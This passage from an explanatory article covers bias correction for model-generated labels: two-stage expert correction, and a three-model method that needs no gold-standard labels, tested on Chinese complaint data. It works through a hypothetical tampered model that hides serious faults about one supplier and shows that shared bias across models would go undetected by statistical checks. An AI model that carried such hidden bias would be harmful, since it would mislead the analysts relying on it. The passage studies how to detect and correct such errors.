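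Chew and Williams propose correcting the labels twice. An expert assigns final labels to a random subset of the items the coders labelled. The analyst uses these to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In the simulations, this removed almost all the bias, and 94% to 96% of the intervals contained the true value. When the coders' labels were informative, the typical error was also 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone.

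The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree. Otherwise mistakes that both coders make will go uncorrected, like the confident errors of the tampered model. Any bias in the expert's labels remains in the result.

Human labels are especially unreliable if the labelers can see the model's answer, as the staff in the earlier example could. Chew and Williams's method allows any kind of error in the coders' labels, so it could correct these errors too, but only if the expert judged the reports without seeing the model's answer.

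### Correction without human labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, August 2026) presents a method that replaces the human sample with three or more imperfect measurements, such as labels from different models. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose shares give seven independent numbers. If the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, the shares depend on seven unknowns: the true rate, and the sensitivity and specificity of each model. The analyst can solve for all seven, provided that at least one chosen model is more likely to give a positive label when the true answer is positive than when it is negative.

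Egami and Shin relax the independence assumption by letting error rates vary with observed features, such as the length or subject of a text. Errors then have to be independent only among items with the same features. The supplier can be one of these features, so the method can handle tampering that affects one model. It would estimate a lower sensitivity for A than for B in that model, and A's corrected rate would be 30%.

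The method fails if the tampering reaches two of the three models. Suppose two of them miss the same 300 serious reports about A, and all their other errors are independent. Solving the equations then gives a rate of about 27% for A and 30% for B, so the false gap remains. The solution counts the clean model's correct flags on those 300 reports as false alarms. If all three models share the bias, the estimate for A is again about 27%.

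Statistical checks would not help much. With three models, seven unknowns fit the seven numbers perfectly, so no information is left to test the assumption. A fourth model makes a test possible, but if all four missed the same 300 reports, the fitted pattern counts would differ from the real ones by fewer than four reports out of 10,000, which is too few to notice.

Shared errors matter even when no model has been tampered with. Egami and Shin tested their method on 1,412 online complaints in China. They used two OpenAI models and one from Meta to identify accusations of wrongdoing by local officials, then estimated how such accusations related to whether officials reported a complaint to their superiors. With human labels for every complaint, the regression coefficient was −1.04. Estimates using one model at a time ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, and Egami and Shin's method gave −0.84. Its 95%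 intervals contained the human-label result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 human labels.

That is a large improvement on the single models, whose intervals contained the human-label result 15% to 57% of the time. But 86% is below the intended 95%, even though nobody is known to have tampered with any of the models. Egami and Shin recommend treating related models as one group and using at least three groups whose errors are likely to have different causes. People who can't see the models' labels can form one of the groups, even if they are less accurate than the models.

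They recommend collecting at least a few reliable human labels if there is serious doubt that the models' errors are independent. The analyst can then use the multiple-model estimate as the prediction in design-based supervised learning. The result no longer depends on independence, and the extra models can still make it more precise.

### When no human standard exists

All the methods that use human labels require someone who can identify the right label, but nobody can do this for a forecast when the model makes it. If a model predicts which suppliers will deliver late next quarter, the manufacturer can't learn how biased the predictions were until the deliveries are due. By then it may have signed the contracts, and someone may have changed the model again. Experts could make their own forecasts for a random sample, but the correction would then show only what the experts would have predicted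 on average.

An open-ended summary has no single correct version to compare it with, but reviewers can answer narrower questions about a random sample, such as whether the original report describes a serious fault and whether the summary mentions it. The manufacturer could then estimate how often the summaries omit serious faults for each supplier. It would be harder to measure whether a summary makes a supplier sound more reliable than it is, because careful readers may disagree. The manufacturer could write down a procedure for settling disagreements and estimate what it would conclude, but another reasonable procedure might give a different answer.
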